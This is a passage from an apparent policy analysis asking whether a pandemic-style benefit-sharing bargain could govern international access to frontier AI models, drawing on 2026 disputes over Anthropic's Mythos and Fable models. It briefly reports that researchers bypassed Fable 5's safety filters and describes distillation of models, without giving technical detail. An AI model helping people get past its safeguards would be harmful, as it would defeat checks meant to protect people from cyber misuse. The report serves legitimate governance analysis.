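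| US exchange | The US would offer monitored model use, aid or security assurances | Allies that acted against weaponised AI, and rivals that stopped certain high-risk development | The parties themselves, perhaps with international inspectors and agreed penalties |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Exporting countries would allow sales of advanced chips | Countries that complied with safeguards for frontier AI | An International AI Agency would monitor, and exporters would withhold chips |
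| US-led allied project | The project would provide frontier models | Allies that shared the costs and met security requirements | The US would lead, and the Agency could inspect |
| Oxford recommendations | Governments and developers would provide models, data, computing credits and licences | Global Majority countries, with safety and consent standards built in | No enforcer named; signatories would make the commitment in a summit declaration |

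### Doubts about trading benefits

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that arrangements like these would make poorer countries less dependent. They argue that benefit-sharing has rarely corrected imbalances of power, and global health is one of their main examples. Despite several international agreements, they write, countries that provide genetic resources usually do not receive the benefits of the resulting research, including pandemic products. They expect the US and China to use AI to win support, much like foreign aid.

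Wiaterek and Snoeij make the claim about global health without examining individual agreements. The PIP Framework has a more mixed record than they suggest. It has paid for work in dozens of countries, but no pandemic has yet tested its promises to supply vaccine. Their argument about AI is stronger because it depends on present incentives. Governments treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and companies expect little profit from many poorer markets.

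Dennis and colleagues identify ways a bad deal could leave the recipient worse off. A provider might require a country to use its cloud service exclusively, or forbid it to develop a competing model. If the country came to rely on the provider's AI and then lost it, it could be more vulnerable than before. Similarly, many transfers of climate technology under the Kyoto Protocol came with restrictive intellectual property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

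Wiaterek and Snoeij don't want to abandon benefit-sharing, and both helped write the later Oxford framework. They want researchers to work out what Global Majority countries could demand together, and suggest that India might lead because AI companies value its market.

A more basic objection is that poorer countries should not have to offer anything in return. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did not directly contribute to it. One reason they give is that inventions draw on knowledge humanity has built up collectively. They also appeal to human rights, the duty to help others, the unfairness of circumstances of birth, and injustice in the global economy.

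On this view, a country would not need to supply data or make safety commitments to deserve a share of AI's benefits. The position resembles delinking in the PABS debate.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the human rights argument is weaker once people's basic needs are met, and that it is unclear whether the duty falls on technology companies or only on states. They leave the choice of institutions to later work. Until someone has a binding duty to provide the benefits, developing countries would still depend on goodwill, which they are trying to avoid in the PABS negotiations.

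### The dispute over Claude Mythos

AI access became a diplomatic issue in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. Internal tests had suggested it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) explains that Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work, under its Project Glasswing programme. According to DIGITIMES's *Mythos sparks access fight as AI models become strategic assets*, the model went to the US government and more than 40 partners.

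An organisation with the model could find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Others, including some close US allies, had to wait. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* reports that the British government's AI testing institute had access, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the original partners. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the European Commission would have to ask for US permission. Both sources are industry websites, so these details are less certain than the restriction itself. If they are correct, the EU had legal authority to regulate frontier models but could not examine one of the most powerful.

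On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer. The government's letter did not detail its security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

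A week after the order, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the technology company Cisco, still had the Preview version, while ENISA had lost access. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted" US organisations. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said there were more than 100 of these organisations, including many of the largest American companies.

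In *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House criticised the restrictions. It argued that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of frontier AI, and that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence available for managing its risks. The June order would also concern a government deciding whether to accept Justen's exchange, because it showed that the US could withdraw AI access from foreign users abruptly and without a detailed explanation, even when the company wanted to keep serving them.

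The terms have since become less restrictive. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

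## Whether the PABS bargain would work for AI

A PABS-style bargain for AI would require countries without frontier AI to have something that AI companies or their governments want. In return, those countries would need to receive AI access that is useful, safe to provide and hard to take back. Nobody appears to have tested the analogy in detail, so any comparisons between PABS and AI below without a cited source are original analysis.

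### What countries without frontier AI can withhold

A dangerous pathogen can emerge almost anywhere, so nearly every country might one day have a sample that vaccine makers need, but far fewer control something that AI companies need. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* counts 193 countries with no frontier developer of their own to tax or regulate, and most of them supply nothing that the US or China would struggle to replace.

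The exceptions are mainly in the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves. guywj's *The Future’s Not Set* proposes that allied "middle powers", meaning countries with some economic weight but no frontier AI, jointly use their control over such supplies as leverage for AI access. A threat to withhold these supplies would be more credible than a threat to withhold a pathogen sequence, because nobody can download a substitute for an ASML machine. But these countries also depend on American technology and military protection, so the US could retaliate.

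Countries can also use money and energy to get access to AI. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy resources and geopolitical position to gain access to advanced US models, while largely giving up the aim of technological independence. The research organisation Forethought argues that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as US companies get. Those with large markets, such as the EU or India, could make this a condition of selling there, but a company would lose little by leaving a small, poor market. Brookings, a US think tank, sees the most realistic opening in physical and industrial AI, where Europe and Japan already have strong manufacturers.

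Every country has data, and Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could become "mere data mines". However, a government can't withhold public text that companies have already copied, though it could restrict hospital records, official archives or recordings of less documented languages. These might be valuable for particular products, but companies can usually build a general-purpose model without any one country's data. In this respect, data is more like COVID-19 samples, which were easy to find, than like Indonesia's H5N1 samples.

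A country could also refuse to enforce safety rules. Richer countries would have some reason to pay for its cooperation, since criminals can launch AI-assisted cyberattacks from anywhere. But the country would endanger its own people too by tolerating those criminals, and if it has few advanced chips, it has little dangerous AI development to give up.

The countries with the most leverage are therefore mostly rich or middle-income, and can negotiate for themselves, as the Emirates did. Many members of the Africa Group would have to rely on those countries to include them in a deal.

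### Tracing what a country contributed

Measuring what a country received would be fairly easy. AI companies charge developers for hosted models by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word, so they already record how much each customer uses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it returns. If the company opened its usage records, an auditor could check whether a country had received its promised share of use.

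A country's contribution is much harder to measure. In *Large Looting Models*, Thomas describes Basecamp Research, a British company that trains biological AI models on genetic data it collects through agreements with communities, national parks and government agencies. If a product makes money, a small part of the profit is supposed to go to the original community. But the community has to trust Basecamp to work out which data led to which product, because outsiders can't trace this through a private model.

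Thomas is a critic of the industry, and a contract could at least let an auditor inspect the training data. That would show whether the company had used a community's data, though not how much the data contributed to a particular product. Contributions would be even harder to measure for a general-purpose model trained on text from most of the world. An AI agreement would probably have to set what companies owe without measuring each country's contribution.

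### What the Nagoya Protocol has raised

The Nagoya Protocol offers some evidence on how well contracts over individual resources work. *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, draws mainly on reports that 96 of the Protocol's 142 members had submitted by March 2026. Only 23 members reported how much money they had received, which totaled about $53 million since the Protocol took effect in 2014. India received $34.6 million, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million, together more than four-fifths of the total. Ten countries reported less than $100,000 each.

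The total is an estimate because countries used different currencies, periods and methods, and South Korea kept its figures confidential to protect trade secrets. Some contracts may also pay more later. One of Ethiopia's agreements included $50,000 up front, $2,000 a year and a 3.5% royalty on net profits. Fifty-nine members also reported benefits other than money, such as training and technology transfer.

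Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), of the law firm Covington & Burling, made their own count from 103 national reports and got a similar total, about $54 million for 22 countries, or $6.2 million a year. They also say that a large company can spend from several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year complying with ABS laws, and that a few spend over $10 million. If so, one or two companies' legal and administrative costs could exceed what all the countries receive. The spending figures call for more caution than the count, because they come from the firm's own practice and Van Vooren is the pharmaceutical industry's lead lawyer on the Pandemic Agreement.

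By comparison, the PIP Framework has raised $350 million in 15 years from one part of one industry. The two totals measure different things, but the gap suggests that standard payments from a few large companies work better than separate contracts for each resource. That is encouraging for AI, since only a few companies make frontier models.

The Convention's members have themselves moved towards standard payments. In November 2024 they agreed on the Cali Fund, which asks large companies that use digital sequence data to pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue into a common pool. Nobody has to trace a sequence to a product, and the agreement lists AI companies among the expected contributors. Thomas cites a rough calculation that a group of technology companies including Nvidia and Microsoft would have owed between $1.5 billion and $3.74 billion for 2024, and says that none of them paid. This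 is weak evidence of how companies will respond, since the agreement came so late in the year, but the agreement says only that companies "should" pay and does not require them to.

Van Vooren and Gevrenova report that a draft study for the Convention estimates the new system's income at between $5 million and $1 billion a year. Income near the top of this range would require clear rules on who pays and whether payment protects a company from separate national claims. Thomas objects that a common pool takes away a community's power to refuse or set its own terms. An AI levy would involve the same trade-off, though most countries would give up little because they have little such power over AI companies.

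### Danger and copying

A donated vaccine dose protects one person and is then used up, but someone given access to a capable AI model may be able to use it to attack others, or use its answers to build a rival model.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and filtering requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model to pass some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying to a weaker model (Hawley, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*). Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to the US government's June order when they got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the filters. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

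Such filters would make shared AI less useful for the purpose that made Mythos so sought after. A national cybersecurity agency would want to search its country's systems for flaws, and much of that work looks like preparation for an attack. The agency would need a version with fewer safeguards to do it properly, and the provider would have to trust the agency before supplying one. WHO can send vaccines even to governments it distrusts, because they can do little harm with them.

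Another concern is that models can be copied through distillation, in which a developer sends a model very many questions and trains another model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

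It is unclear how much China has gained from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Even if the US official is wrong, the official's belief would affect any sharing agreement, because Washington would worry that other countries might pass on their AI access. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports a similar worry in June, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models. A provider could limit each recipient's use and watch for the huge volumes of questions that distillation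 normally requires, but governments might not want a foreign company monitoring how their agencies use AI. Some recipients might also see distillation as technology transfer, which PABS is meant to encourage.

### Open-weight models and paid services

Countries that provide pathogens have less bargaining power in the PABS talks because there are alternatives, whereas alternatives in AI would help the countries receiving access. A country that can download a good open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, has less reason to accept demanding terms for a private one. The leading companies and their governments therefore could not ask for as much in return for AI access.

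The June dispute gave some evidence of how close the alternatives are. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, and its developer, Moonshot, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous, and the test covered only the flaws in one report. Anthropic still describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a country that wanted this ability could not get the same quality elsewhere.

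Some commentators think restricting American models mainly helps their competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says the June order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. But a downloaded model still needs expensive chips and reliable electricity to run, so computing capacity could be worth more to a poor country than permission to use a particular model.

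A promised share of AI is also worth less when governments can buy access as ordinary customers. Suppose a health ministry sent Fable 5.2 10 billion tokens of documents in a year and received 1 billion tokens of answers. At listed prices, it would pay $80,000 for the documents and $40,000 for the answers, a total of $120,000. Many governments could afford that without a treaty, whereas having the money was often not enough to get early COVID-19 vaccines. A guaranteed share of AI would matter most if a company held back its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or if there was too little computing capacity to meet demand.

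### Whether the provider would keep its promise

A company or its government can end AI access at any time, whereas a manufacturer can't take back vaccine doses that a country has already received. The June order against Anthropic took effect immediately, and the company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

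Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

US law might give foreign users some protection, but not much. The Commerce Department based its order on its power to control technology exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is more doubtful, noting that users never see a hosted model's weights or source code and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might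 reply that distillation makes using a model equivalent to obtaining it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order, but even if it succeeds, Congress could pass a clearer law.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Such a process would make cut-offs more predictable but would not give other countries a right to continued service.

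Vaccine contracts have a similar weakness. In 2021, India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccines when its own cases surged, even though other countries were relying on its largest manufacturer. A PABS contract would bind the manufacturer but might not help if the manufacturer's government stopped the shipment. The problem is worse for AI because the promise of access has to hold for as long as a country depends on the model.

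It is also unclear who would make AI companies sign. Their home governments could require them to share as a condition of operating, but the agreement would then depend on the governments most likely to cut off AI access. Countries with large markets could instead refuse to let a company sell there until it signed, much as KEI proposes for vaccines. This could work without the US government's consent, but it could not force an American company to defy a US export ban.

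*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, says that states need new ways to make commitments and assure each other that they are complying, and explores whether AI agents that follow treaties could help. Forethought wants future superintelligent AI to refuse to help the US or China disempower other countries. Both ideas might limit what a model would do to a country, but neither would keep the service running if the provider switched it off. A country could get more security by hosting the data centres itself, because the provider would then lose capacity if it broke the agreement.

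### A hypothetical share of computing capacity

Suppose an AI company had 100,000 chips for running its models and agreed to the production shares in Article 12. In an emergency, it would donate the use of at least 10,000 chips and reserve enough others at affordable prices to bring the total to 20,000. It could use the other 80,000 for its ordinary customers. Much would depend on how terms such as "emergency" and "affordable" were defined.

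Suppose half of the company's 100,000 chips run its best model, which answers 100 requests per chip each hour, and the other half run a small model that answers 1,000. The company then answers 55 million requests an hour. If the agreement counted requests, the company could donate its 10%, or 5.5 million, by running the small model on 5,500 chips, without giving anyone access to the best model. If the agreement instead required 10,000 chips running the best model, recipients would get only 1 million answers an hour, but those answers would be much better.

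The price of the reserved share also matters. If the company reserved another 10,000 chips for its best model, and each request cost 5 cents to answer and normally sold for 10 cents, recipients would pay $36 million for 30 days at cost or $72 million at the normal price.

Negotiators would need to settle at least five terms:

| Term | Definition that would favour the company | Definition that would favour recipients |
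|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Only chips it owns and uses to serve customers | Rented chips and those used for training as well |
| Model version | Any model it still offers | Its most capable model, even if not yet public |
| Price | A discount on the normal price | The cost of running the model |
| Trigger | An emergency that an international body has declared | Early signs of a threat, or no trigger at all |
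| Permitted users | Government agencies that the company has vetted | Hospitals, universities and local companies as well |

Deciding when sharing should begin would be especially difficult. WHO has a formal procedure for declaring a pandemic emergency, but no international body has an equivalent for AI. Much of the value of a model such as Mythos lies in using it early, so a share that began only after a declared emergency might come too late. Countries also could not stockpile capacity in advance, because computing time is lost if it isn't used. A continuous share would avoid these problems, but the company would have to give up as much as 20% of its capacity permanently, whereas under Article 12 vaccine makers provide their 20% only during a pandemic emergency.
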